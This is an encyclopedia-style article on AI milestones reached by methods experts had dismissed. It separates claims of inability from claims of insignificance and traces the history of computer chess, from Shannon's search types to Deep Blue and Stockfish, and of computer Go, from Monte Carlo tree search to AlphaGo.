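# AI milestones reached by methods experts said would not count

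## What counts as dismissing a method?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long measured progress by milestones. A milestone is a level of performance on a task, such as beating the world chess champion, that someone specifies before any machine reaches it. A method is the general technique a system uses to get there. In several well-known cases, including chess, Go and machine translation, leading specialists had considered the method that eventually succeeded and dismissed it. Some had said it could not work, while others had said it might well work but that its success would mean very little.

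The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter did both for chess. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about minds and formal systems, he predicted that programs able to beat anyone at chess "will not be exclusively chess programs". They would be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because they preferred to talk about poetry. In February 1996, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won the opening game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," Hofstadter said in a New York Times report, reprinted as The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess "the way you can fly without flapping your wings".

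His 1979 forecast is a claim of inability, which means a claim that a method (here, a program built only for chess) cannot reach a milestone, or cannot reach it within a stated time. His 1996 remark is a claim of insignificance, which means a claim that reaching the milestone by that method would not show intelligence, understanding or scientific progress.

A result can refute a claim of inability. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, called Hofstadter's forecast "thoroughly disproved" after the 1996 match, although Kasparov had won it. Deep Blue did disprove the forecast in May 1997, when it beat Kasparov over six games. No game could settle the other claim, because it is a judgement about what the result means. The AI researcher Drew McDermott agreed with Hofstadter about what the machine did, but in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997)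 he used the same image of flight to reach the opposite verdict. He wrote that denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an airplane really flies because its wings don't flap.

The distinction also affects which experts count as wrong. In the same 1996 report, the philosopher John Searle took for granted that machines would come to play chess better than people. He thought this no more important than pocket calculators being better at addition. Deep Blue's later victory did not contradict him, and anyone who lists him among the experts it refuted has mistaken "it would prove nothing" for "it won't happen".

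Some claims that a result is insignificant can be partly tested against evidence. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, complained in 1997 that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing. That is partly a claim about whether the work produced ideas useful elsewhere, which historians can investigate, though it takes much longer than checking who won a match.

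### Four families of method

The methods specialists dismissed or preferred fall into four broad families, which differ mainly in where a system's competence comes from.

In systems built on hand-written rules, programmers and subject experts write down what they know as explicit instructions, such as "if the patient has this symptom, consider that disease" or "if the French noun is feminine, change the adjective." *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) describes a period when AI researchers widely believed they would solve intelligence by encoding human skills as formal rules and human knowledge as databases. Until the mid-1980s, AI textbooks often did not mention learning, because researchers discounted it as memorization.

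Search means examining many possible sequences of moves or steps and choosing by their outcomes. A chess program lists its legal moves, then the replies to each, then the replies to those, and scores the positions where it stops. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, a history of computer chess by Nathan Ensmenger (2011), gives averages of 38 legal moves per turn and 84 turns per game. At that rate, looking four turns ahead (two for each player) means examining about two million lines of play. For a whole game, the number of lines has more than 130 digits, so the program has to stop early and estimate how good each position is. The estimate can start from a crude count of one point for a pawn, three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen. Little else in the program requires knowledge of chess, and people often call the approach "brute force".

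A program that learns statistics from data counts things in examples, and its designer chooses what it counts. McDermott mentions hidden Markov models, which most speech recognizers of the 1990s used instead of handwritten rules for how each word sounds. Such a program treats a recording as evidence about a sequence of speech sounds that it cannot observe directly. It estimates from earlier recordings how likely each sound is to follow another and to produce a given signal, then picks the most probable sequence.

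A neural network is a program made of many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, engineers run an example through it, measure how far the output is from the desired one, and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times. The designer doesn't have to decide in advance which features of the data matter. In 1997 McDermott described neural nets as one tool among several, a technique that "appears to work some of the time". By the late 2010s, according to Chollet, deep learning (the use of networks with many layers) had become an intellectual near-monopoly in AI.

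These boundaries are blurry. Neural networks also learn statistics from data, in a loose sense, and it is worth separating them mainly because many specialists accepted one and distrusted the other. Successful systems mix the families too. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1996 he admitted that he had not understood that brute force would be what brought computers level with people. He had expected it to be selectivity, his word for knowing where to look. But he also pointed out that Deep Blue had some of both. So when a specialist says that search will fail, it matters whether he means search alone or search with something added. (Rich Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" later turned the contest between built-in human knowledge and sheer computation into a general thesis.)

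### The AI effect

Hofstadter's change of mind about chess is an example of the AI effect, the tendency to stop calling a task intelligent once a machine does it. In 1950, in the first published article on programming a computer to play chess, the mathematician Claude Shannon wrote that success would force people either to admit that mechanized thinking is possible or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'".

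The best-known formulation comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler and is usually misquoted. Hofstadter printed it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". According to his *CV*, Tesler actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", around 1970.

The misquotation is about the name of a research field, while Tesler's own remark was about human vanity. *As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore* (Garson O'Toole, 2024) gives the example of programs for symbolic mathematics, which factor polynomials and integrate functions. They became so good that the subject moved out of AI and into the study of algorithms. A subject can be reclassified this way without anyone denying that the programs show intelligence. Tesler explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a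 machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence.

Pamela McCorduck gave the classic description of this kind of dismissal in her history of AI, *Machines Who Think* (1979). Every time somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, a "chorus of critics" replied that it wasn't thinking. In *The AI effect today* (2025), Primož Krašovec takes her to mean that the denial always comes after the fact, and offers a psychological explanation. People experience their own intelligence as awareness and cannot easily imagine one without the other, so they conclude that a capable machine, which in his view plainly has no awareness, has no intelligence either.

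The explanation may be right for some critics, but "always" is too strong. Searle called chess a trivial game more than a year before Kasparov lost a match. The people who reject a milestone after it is reached may also never have accepted it beforehand. In the small sample of three men in the 1996 newspaper report, only Hofstadter had moved his standard, and he said so openly. Simon said that Deep Blue thinks, which fits what he had written with Allen Newell and Clifford Shaw in 1958, that a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Searle had already written a book against the possibility of mechanical thought.

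People still make such claims. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Silvia De Toffoli and Duede responded in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* with a new definition of proof, which requires a proof to give people insight and understanding.

### When revising a test is fair

One can reasonably argue for changing a test after a machine has passed it. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that benchmarks, the standard sets of problems on which researchers score AI systems, are only samples, because nobody can try a system on every input it might meet. If a system does well on the sample but lacks the quality that the sample stood for, the sample was a bad proxy. The psychologist Steven Pinker, writing in 2022 about language models (systems that assign probabilities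 to text), argued that it makes no sense in science to fix a single benchmark "once and for all", because researchers need more sensitive instruments as theories compete.

Chollet applies this to the AI effect, which he thinks rests on a confusion. A person who plays chess well must have learned it using a general ability to learn, so observers can safely infer that ability from the skill. They can't make the same inference about a chess program, because its skill came from its programmers and reflects their intelligence. Chollet argues that developers can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task by giving a program enough built-in knowledge or training data, so skill at one task doesn't demonstrate intelligence unless the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range.

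This seems right, but it only defends claims that a method's success would be insignificant. It doesn't defend someone who said a chess-only program could not win.

The argument can also be pushed too far. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) holds that benchmarks are of no value for inferring general intelligence from correct answers, since a test taker may have had the answer key. But if no performance could ever count, the denial no longer depends on what a machine can do. McDermott had a good answer to a related complaint, that Deep Blue searches "blindly". He argued that any real explanation of intelligence will break it down into small steps that are not themselves intelligent, and that this applies to neurons too. He agreed that Deep Blue was unintelligent, or at most a "little bit" intelligent, but because it was narrow. It could not pick up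 a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won. That complaint is more useful because somebody can build a test for breadth.

Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmark consists of small puzzles on colored grids. Each puzzle has its own hidden rule, which the solver has to work out from about three examples. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that nobody should be able to prepare for any particular puzzle. They released a harder second version in early 2025. A third version, made of interactive games without instructions, followed in 2026. At its launch, the organizers said that top scores would not prove artificial general intelligence, by which they mean the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

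The top scores came within months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in the standard test setup and 99.9% in a setup that let it keep its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. The organizers stood by the claim they had put on record in advance about the significance of such scores, and began thinking about the next test. They also reported that one of their expectations about ability had been wrong. They had thought AI systems would go on needing more actions than people to solve unfamiliar games, but in the second setup Astra needed fewer than the median human on 96% of levels.

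In *Summits and Goalposts*, the essayist gus1365199 suggests a way to tell fair revisions from excuses, borrowed from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, calculated where it should be, and found Neptune. Ptolemaic astronomers, by contrast, kept adding epicycles that accounted for old observations but predicted nothing new. Similarly, a critic who replaces a test that a machine has passed with a definite new one risks being proved wrong, while a critic who only adds that the machine still isn't really intelligent does not.

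### The questions and the evidence

Four questions sort out any particular case:

1. Who dismissed the method, and when?
2. Did they say that it could not reach the milestone, or that reaching it would not matter?
3. What method did reach it? The answer may be a mixture, and a specialist who was wrong about one ingredient may have been right about another.
4. Which experts disagreed beforehand? If respected specialists were already backing the method, the field was divided, which is a much milder failure than a field that was unanimous and wrong.

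The evidence must be a dated statement about the method by someone who worked on it or on the task. For instance, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued against fully automatic high-quality translation in 1960 and gave a reason.

Later recollections do not count. Davis writes that Hofstadter's forecast seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979, "if memory serves", and acknowledges that this may be hindsight. His memory may well be right, but it cannot show that an expert disagreed at the time. Attributions can also be unreliable. Three well-known books credit McCarthy with saying that as soon as something works, no one calls it AI anymore, but O'Toole could trace that attribution back only to October 2011, after McCarthy's death. Even careful historians get dates wrong. Ensmenger presents Hofstadter's remark about chess and thought as a response to Deep Blue's victory, which makes it look like an excuse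 for the defeat, but Hofstadter had made the remark fifteen months earlier.

Forecasts about timing alone don't count as dismissing a method either. Scientific American (1990) recounts that in January 1988 a reporter asked Kasparov whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, and he answered "No way". The computer Deep Thought did it that same year. McDermott told his students after the 1996 match that computers were many years from challenging the best humans, and admitted his mistake in 1997. Both forecasts were wrong, but neither mentioned a method. The two men may have misjudged how fast chips would improve or how much money IBM would spend.

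Hofstadter's own forecast is a borderline case. It has a date and concerns a kind of program, but he labelled it speculation, and chess programming was not his field. Shannon's 1950 verdict has neither problem. He described two ways to program chess, one that examines every line to a limited depth and one that follows only the promising lines. He preferred the second and wrote that the first would be "both slow and a weak player".

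## Which method won at chess?

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Shannon called the two kinds of program Type A and Type B. He had a low opinion of Type A, which examines every line of play to a fixed depth, and he supported it with arithmetic. He assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand lines, and three moves by each side give roughly a billion. A computer that scored a million positions a second, which he considered very optimistic, would take more than 16 minutes over each move and still see only three moves ahead, whereas a world champion could occasionally work out a combination 15 or 20 moves long.

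A Type B program makes two changes. It follows forcing lines (checks, captures, threats) until the position settles down, because counting pieces halfway through an exchange of queens gives a nonsensical score. It also ignores moves that look pointless, with a stricter filter the deeper it goes. Shannon had human masters in mind. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked masters to think aloud while choosing a move, and in one experiment the master considered just 44 positions. Shannon thought a computer should calculate more than a person does, since it is fast and accurate, but he expected even a little selection to help a lot.

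The first programs did not contradict Shannon's preference for Type B. According to UC Irvine's course notes, *ICS 180A, Spring 1997*, an early Type A program at Los Alamos took 12 minutes to look two moves ahead for each side on a 6-by-6 board, and could beat weak players. A Type B program on a faster IBM machine took 8 minutes to look equally far ahead in full chess, and played like a passable amateur. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon* records that Type B remained the more popular design until the 1970s.

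### How a program looks ahead

The basic procedure is called minimax. Shannon illustrated it with a position in which White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, making nine final positions. High scores are good for White.

1. The program scores all nine positions. Shannon's sample formula adds up the pieces, takes off half a point for each weak pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each available move. He said that these last two weights were only his rough estimates.
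2. For each White move, it assumes that Black will choose the reply with the lowest score. In Shannon's example, this makes White's three moves worth +1, −7 and −6.
3. It plays the move with the highest of these values, +1.

A deeper search alternates in the same way, starting from the final positions and working back to the present one.

Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer with less work. Suppose the program has worked out that White's first move is worth +1, and the first reply it tries to the second move scores −7. Black could choose that reply, so the second move is worth −7 at best, and the program can skip Black's other two replies. It can also drop the third move after one reply if it tries the −6 reply first. It has then scored five positions instead of nine. The saving depends on the order, and if the program had started with White's worst move and finished with the best, it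 would have had to score all nine.

Alpha-beta's savings over minimax grow rapidly with depth. If every position has W legal moves and the program looks D half-moves ahead (a half-move is a move by one side), minimax scores W^D final positions. *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) gives the minimum for alpha-beta, reached when it always tries the best move first, as W^(D/2) + W^(D/2) − 1 for even D. With 35 moves per position and a depth of six half-moves, minimax scores 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, final positions, while perfectly ordered alpha-beta scores 35³ + 35³ − 1, or 85,749.

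This answers much of Shannon's objection. With his figures of 30 moves and a millionth of a second per position, a search with perfect move ordering would take about a twentieth of a second instead of 16 minutes. No real program orders its moves perfectly, because one that could would not need to search. But a program that orders them fairly well can search much deeper in the same time.

Shannon wrote without knowing about alpha-beta. Allen Newell, Clifford Shaw and Herbert Simon published the idea of pruning a minimax search in 1958, and Marsland reports that others trace it to John McCarthy's group at MIT. Shannon's filter discards moves that seem bad, while alpha-beta skips only lines that provably cannot affect the choice. Alpha-beta therefore greatly reduced the computation needed for Type A search without adding any risk of overlooking a good move.

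### The turn to full-width search

By the early 1970s, progress had stalled. Richard Greenblatt's program Mac Hack had reached "Class C", just below the median for human tournament players, in the late 1960s, and no later program had held a higher rating. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion, wrote in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973) that the structure of the leading programs "cannot be extended to play Master level chess".

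Berliner's main objection to fixed-depth search was what he called the horizon effect. A program that stops at a fixed depth ignores anything beyond that depth. If it is about to lose a bishop, it may throw away a pawn to delay the loss past the last move it examines, and then count the bishop as saved. Berliner's alternative was CAPS-II, a program that analyzed threats and their causes. In his thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974), he reported that it regularly looked ten half-moves ahead, compared with five for the best existing programs, because it considered only about 1.5 to 3 moves per position. It solved some deep tactical problems but did not play good chess.

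Of the dismissals in chess, this is the clearest claim that a method could not work. It names a method, a level of play and a reason, and it came from someone who knew both chess and programming. The stalled ratings were weak evidence for it, because Mac Hack and the strongest program that followed it, Northwestern University's Chess 3.6, both searched only selected moves. Their ratings may have stalled because they selected moves badly rather than because search had reached its limit.

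David Slate and Larry Atkin, who wrote Chess 3.6, had come to distrust its filter, which picked the "best n" moves to explore at earlier positions. The filter used the same crude scoring formula that the program used to judge final positions. Shannon had warned about this. A move that leaves a piece open to capture looks terrible but is sometimes the strongest move on the board. Because mistakes add up, even a filter that keeps the right move 95% of the time will keep all six right moves in a line of six half-moves only about 74% of the time.

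When Slate and Atkin rewrote the program as Chess 4.0 in 1973, they "dumped selective searching in favor of full-width searching, ostensibly a more primitive algorithm" (quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)*). McCarthy later dated the change to about 1969, but the programmers' own account is better evidence. Their later versions searched one half-move deep, then two, then three, using each pass to suggest a good order of moves for the next. These versions also stored the positions they had examined, to avoid analyzing them again when a different sequence of moves led to them.

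Chess 4.0 won the North American computer championship within months, then lost to a program called Chaos at the first world computer championship in 1974. The Northwestern program eventually won eight North American titles, but three came before it switched to full-width search. Tournament wins alone don't make a strong case for that method.

Belle, a machine that Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built with special hardware for chess, provided better evidence for full-width search. At the 1980 world championship it tied for first place with Chaos, one of the few remaining selective programs, and won the playoff convincingly. Marsland called this perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search more than makes up for an apparent lack of knowledge. But it was only one playoff, and Belle's hardware gave it an advantage. The history of Cray Blitz, the 1983 champion, may be stronger evidence. Its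 programmers started with selective search and found that the time it saved was often not worth the risk, so they switched to full-width search when they got a faster computer. Selective programs could still do well, though, and one of them, Awit, tied for second place at a tournament in 1983.

Belle earned a US master rating in 1983, ten years after Berliner had argued that programs of its general kind could not reach that level. He had been right about the horizon effect, which programmers spent years trying to reduce, but the effect did not keep programs below master level. Berliner later developed Hitech, one of the strongest chess machines of the 1980s, which used special hardware to generate moves. "Brute force is a practical way of doing things," he says in *Silicon Champions of the Game* (Peterson, 1997).

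Marsland wrote in 1991, eighteen years after Chess 4.0, that the AI community still did not readily accept that depth could make up for knowledge. He also wrote that almost every method that reputable AI experts had proposed for chess had failed. In *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (1991), Levinson, Hsu and colleagues attributed the field's lack of interest partly to the success of brute force, which seemed to leave little reason to work on anything else. This suggests that some researchers accepted that search worked but found it boring.

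Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist on that panel, listed the power of brute force among computer chess's contributions to AI, but he expected conventional methods to remain inadequate for beating the world champion in a match "for a long time to come". He said it was still easy to set up positions that a program would not understand even if it ran a thousand times faster.

### How much of Deep Blue was brute force?

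Deep Blue used full-width search to beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. Full-width search had by then been the standard way to write a strong chess program for many years, though people often describe the match as a despised method proving the experts wrong. The match surprised people because of how well a program using this method could play.

Deep Blue combined a parallel IBM computer with custom chess chips and examined about 200 million positions a second. At that speed, it could examine Shannon's billion positions in five seconds, even without pruning. It also searched some selected lines much further than the rest. This was the first of Shannon's Type B improvements, which programmers had kept when they gave up his filter. McCarthy later heard that Deep Blue also discarded some moves deep in the search.

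Deep Blue also had a great deal of chess knowledge. *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) gives a different explanation for its victory in each half. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan credited "brute calculating ability". Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata pointed out that Deep Blue had only doubled its speed since losing to Kasparov in 1996. They estimated that it considered four or five moves per position after pruning, so doubling its speed would let it search only a fraction of a half-move deeper. Yet Kasparov and the watching grandmasters all noticed a change in the quality of its play.

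Simon and Munakata therefore attributed most of the improvement to knowledge. Deep Blue probably had a library of tens of thousands of opening lines, and it could adjust a piece's value to suit the position, so that a bishop might be worth more with one arrangement of pawns than another. Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster who had helped the team, and the IBM researcher Murray Campbell also claimed important advances in Deep Blue's chess knowledge.

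I find no reason to choose one explanation for everything.

Simon and Munakata were explaining one year's improvement, and their argument is persuasive for that year, although neither was on the team. It doesn't cover how computers had already come close to Kasparov's level. Peterson cites experiments showing that chess programs play better on faster computers simply because they search more.

Feng-hsiung Hsu, who worked on Deep Blue and its predecessor Deep Thought, told the 1991 panel that capable chess experts had repeatedly adjusted Deep Thought's scoring formula without much improvement, and had occasionally made the program play worse. He proposed that experts should only name the features that matter, such as isolated pawns, and leave most of the weighting to statistics from recorded games.

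### What the critics had denied

Deep Blue refuted fewer critics than its fame suggests. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus is often named as one of them. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) divided intelligent activity into four types and argued that only two could be programmed. Significant progress on the others would require an entirely different sort of computer, of which the brain was the only known prototype. This was a very broad claim about what existing kinds of computer could not do, but his best-known remark about chess was much narrower. According to *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, a magazine reported in 1966 his contention that no computer could *yet* play a decent game, and described how a ten-year-old had beaten the leading program. Later computer victories did not refute that remark, because it was about the programs of the time.

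In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a chess program able to beat anyone would need general intelligence. This proved wrong, but Davis thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, because in 1996 Kasparov had stepped back from the game, worked out where Deep Blue was weak and exploited it, while the machine could not have answered "What is checkmate?" A year later a machine with the same limitation won. Davis had said beforehand that his essential point about abstraction would stand whatever happened in the next match. That may be true of intelligence in general, but it means the point can no longer be used to predict anything about chess. Hofstadter later dismissed Deep Blue's success as insignificant. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" he asks in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, arguing that its play reveals nothing about how Kasparov understands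 a chessboard.

McCarthy explained his complaint about racing fruit flies in *AI as Sport*, his 1997 review in Science. He named three things human players do that tournament programs no longer did or had never done. People consider only promising moves. They notice when a move fails for the same reason as a similar one, whereas programs rejected the same moves millions of times. They also divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, analyze these somewhat separately, and then consider how they interact. He thought that on a board 32 squares wide, people would play almost as well as before, but existing programs would be unable to search deeply. He wanted tournaments to severely limit computation, to push programmers back toward these ideas.

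McDermott was answering a different criticism, that Deep Blue merely searches "blindly". When people told him that grandmasters do not examine 200 million possibilities a second, he asked how they knew. Usually they meant that grandmasters are not *aware* of doing so. But suppose a master's skill comes from comparing the position with 10,000 others he has studied. We call it insight when the right one "just occurs to" him, but we would call the same 10,000 comparisons mechanical in a computer, because we could watch every step.

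This argument works well against anyone who relies on introspection, and it also weakens de Groot's evidence, since masters thinking aloud can report only what they notice. It doesn't answer McCarthy, who was asking why a computer needed many millions of times as much calculation as a person, and whether anyone had learned much from supplying that much calculation. McDermott himself tended to agree that grandmasters don't search the way Deep Blue does.

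How much anyone learned from computer chess is still debatable. Ensmenger concludes that it produced little fundamental theory and drew researchers away from more productive work. On the 1991 panel, however, David Wilkins listed several techniques that had spread from chess to other areas of AI, including alpha-beta and searching one level deeper at a time. Schaeffer agreed that some of the search methods were useful elsewhere, but doubted that the results justified the effort. So even some people who wrote game-playing programs supported McCarthy's complaint.

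### What strong engines do now

Most chess programs are still closer to Type A, with some Type B selectivity. Stockfish, the leading open-source engine, runs an alpha-beta search but spends much less effort on moves that look unpromising. In 2020 its developers added a small neural network to score positions, and they later removed the hand-written formula. The network's weights are set by training. This takes Hsu's proposal further than he did, because nobody has to specify that isolated pawns matter.

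In 1997, neural networks would have been a risky bet for chess. Peterson reported that they had produced excellent backgammon programs but had generally done less well in games without dice, such as chess. Some researchers were trying to build chess programs that learned anyway. Robert Levinson's program Morph, which he described to the 1991 panel, learned patterns from its own games and chose a move by scoring only the positions one half-move ahead.

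In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's evaluations of the possible moves in positions from 10 million games. The network rates each legal move, and the program plays the highest-rated one without examining any replies. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess.

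Shannon's intuition that programs should search selectively looks better now than in 1980. AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, beat Stockfish while examining about a thousandth as many positions, which showed that good judgment can replace a great deal of search. McCarthy's belief that champion-level chess needs far less computation than Deep Blue used is harder to assess, because a large neural network does much more calculation for each position.

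Shannon was less right about where the judgment would come from. He thought programmers would have to give the computer an exact and completely explicit description of each kind of position, and he thought the known ways of making a program improve itself were impractical. Berliner did build his chess concepts into CAPS-II by hand. The networks, however, acquired their judgment through training, and the one that plays without search learned from scores that Stockfish had produced by searching.

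## Which method won at Go?

Full-width search worked in chess partly because a crude count of the pieces gives a fair idea of who is winning. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. The stones never move, but a connected group comes off the board if the opponent occupies every empty point next to it. All stones are worth the same, so a program learns very little about who is winning by counting them. It has to judge which groups will survive, and that can depend on stones on the far side of the board or on a fight that hasn't started yet.

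In IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* (2014), the computer scientists Jonathan Schaeffer, Martin Müller and Akihiro Kishimoto gave two reasons why the method that worked for chess failed at Go. First, a Go player can have more than 250 legal moves, compared with about 40 in chess, and a game lasts about 350 moves. Second, and more important in their view, Go positions are hard to score.

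Some arithmetic supports them. With 250 moves per position, looking six half-moves ahead means scoring 250⁶, or about 244 trillion, final positions. Alpha-beta pruning with perfect move ordering would cut this to about 31 million, which Deep Blue could have examined in a fraction of a second. But examining them doesn't help a program that can't tell who is ahead in each one. Six half-moves are also less than 2% of a typical game.

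### How far away did Go seem?

The most famous forecast dates from 1997, soon after Deep Blue's victory, when Piet Hut told the New York Times, "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go" (quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Google’s New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go*). Hut was an astrophysicist who loved the game but did not write Go programs. In a 2016 column reprinted by the Deccan Herald, the reporter who interviewed him called Hut's forecast the prevailing wisdom of the time. By then Hut had told him, "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction."

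It may be too strong to call pessimism about computer Go the prevailing view. Finney (1997) reported in a mailing-list message, *Re: Computers and games*, that players of the Foresight Exchange, an online betting game, gave about a 60% chance that a computer would be Go champion before 2020.

Specialists had become more optimistic by the 2010s. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, guessed in a 2014 interview with Wired that a computer would beat the grandmasters in about ten years. Schaeffer said that year that he now found it plausible this would happen soon, though "Ten years ago, I thought that wouldn't happen in my lifetime". After DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, Jon Diamond, the president of the British Go Association, told Smithsonian magazine that he had expected such a win to take another five to ten years.

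DeepMind still presents the result as a defeat for expert opinion. In *From games to biology and beyond*, its chief executive, Hassabis (2026), writes that it came a decade before many experts thought possible. Brundage (2016) disputed this account in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, within weeks of the Fan Hui result. He knew of no rigorous effort to collect expert opinion on computer Go, so he thought the claim rested on a few selected remarks. He also cited people who had expected faster progress. Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, told him in 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in playing strength and predicted that programs would overtake people in four years, about a year too early.

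Brundage's objection seems right, but his counterexamples are also selected remarks, and he reported Bowling's from memory. Yamashita's forecast is better evidence because he made it years in advance. Even so, extending a trend did not reliably give the right answer. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom extended a gain of about one amateur rank a year and estimated that programs might beat the world champion in about a decade.

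Coulom's ten years is a forecast about timing. He could hardly have been dismissing the method, because half of it was his own.

### Judging a position by random play

Around 2005, Go programmers found a way to avoid scoring unfinished positions. Starting from a given position, the program plays random legal moves for both sides until the game is over and easy to score, then records who won. One playout gives almost no information about the position, but thousands of them give a win rate. If random games from move A end in a win 73% of the time and those from move B only 54%, A is probably better.

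This has an obvious flaw. A move that loses to one good reply may still win most random games, because a random opponent seldom finds that reply. Monte Carlo tree search deals with the problem by remembering results and spending more playouts on the strongest moves for each side. The program repeats four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, it follows the moves already in its tree until it reaches the edge of the tree.
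2. From there, it plays a random game to the end.
3. It adds the win or loss to the record of every position it passed through on the way.
4. It adds a new position to the tree.

The program needs a rule for choosing moves in the first step. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published the best-known one in 2006, under the name UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". At each position it chooses the move with the highest value of

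w/n + c × √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of playouts that have gone through the move, w is how many of those the player to move won, N is the number of playouts through the current position, and c is a constant the programmer sets. The first term favors moves that have done well, and the second adds a bonus for moves the program has barely tried.

Suppose the program has run 20 playouts over three moves, and c is 1:

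| Move | Wins / playouts | Win rate | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 / 12 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.17 |
| B | 3 / 6 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.21 |
| C | 0 / 2 | 0.00 | 1.22 | 1.22 |

The program tries C next, although C has lost both its games, because two games are little evidence. If C loses again, its total falls to 1.01 and the program turns to B. If B loses too, its total falls to 1.09 and A gets the next playout. Over many thousands of playouts, the program spends most of its effort on the best moves for both sides, so the win rates depend less and less on replies that a competent opponent would never make. When time runs out, the program usually plays the move with the most wins, since a move with 65,000 wins in 100,000 playouts is a safer choice than one with 7 wins in 10.

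Before random playouts succeeded at Go, programmers seem to have neglected the method more than they attacked it. The physicist Bernd Brügmann tried it in a Go program in 1993, but few people followed up for about ten years. Most programmers were trying to write down what good players know. David Fotland, who wrote one of the best programs of that kind, argued in 2002 that a strong Go program would teach us more about "making computers think like people" than a strong chess program would, according to Kurzweil Library's *In an Ancient Game, Computing’s Future* (2002). Random playouts, which produced the next advance, were less like human thought than anything in Deep Blue. Fotland later added them to his own program.

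The programs improved quickly. A decade after Deep Blue's win, Scientific American's *Silicon Smackdown* reported that a new algorithm could take on strong human players. In August 2009, Fuego, a program from Müller's group at the University of Alberta, beat the professional Chou Chun-hsun without a handicap on a small 9-by-9 board. The Alberta researchers called their program a "know-nothing machine". That description was slightly less accurate for later versions, whose playouts favored obvious moves such as saving stones from immediate capture. On the full board, though, the best programs had reached only strong amateur level by 2014, and progress had slowed.

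### AlphaGo

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks, a policy network that proposes moves and a value network that estimates who will win. DeepMind trained them in stages.

The policy network first learned to predict the moves of strong human players from about 30 million positions in games on KGS, an online Go server. It then played against earlier versions of itself, and after each game, training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The improved network then played 30 million games against itself. DeepMind trained the value network to predict the winner from a single position in each game, because positions from the same game are so similar that a network can memorize the result instead of learning to judge positions. According to the *AlphaGo tutorial slides*, training the value network took a week on 50 graphics chips (GPUs). The slides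 call the result the first strong evaluation function for Go, "previously thought impossible", but don't name anyone who had thought so.

The networks changed the search in two places. First, AlphaGo multiplied the bonus for a little-tried move by the probability that the policy network gave it. In the example above, if the network had given C a probability of one in a hundred, the search would rarely have explored it. Second, when AlphaGo reached a new position, it averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one quick playout. Playouts were still part of the method in 2016, although a simple learned model now chose their moves.

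AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the previous decade, 4–1, losing only the fourth game (Wikipedia, *Computer Go*). In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player.

Hardware may explain part of AlphaGo's success. The largest version in DeepMind's first paper used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, more than any Go program before it. Brundage estimated that the version with a single GPU would have been only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone. He also pointed out that Facebook, with a team of one or two people compared with DeepMind's 15 to 20, had built a program that combined neural networks with tree search shortly before AlphaGo's victory became public. Before the Lee Sedol match, he extrapolated from the relationship between AlphaGo's hardware and its playing strength and concluded that it had a very good chance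 of winning.

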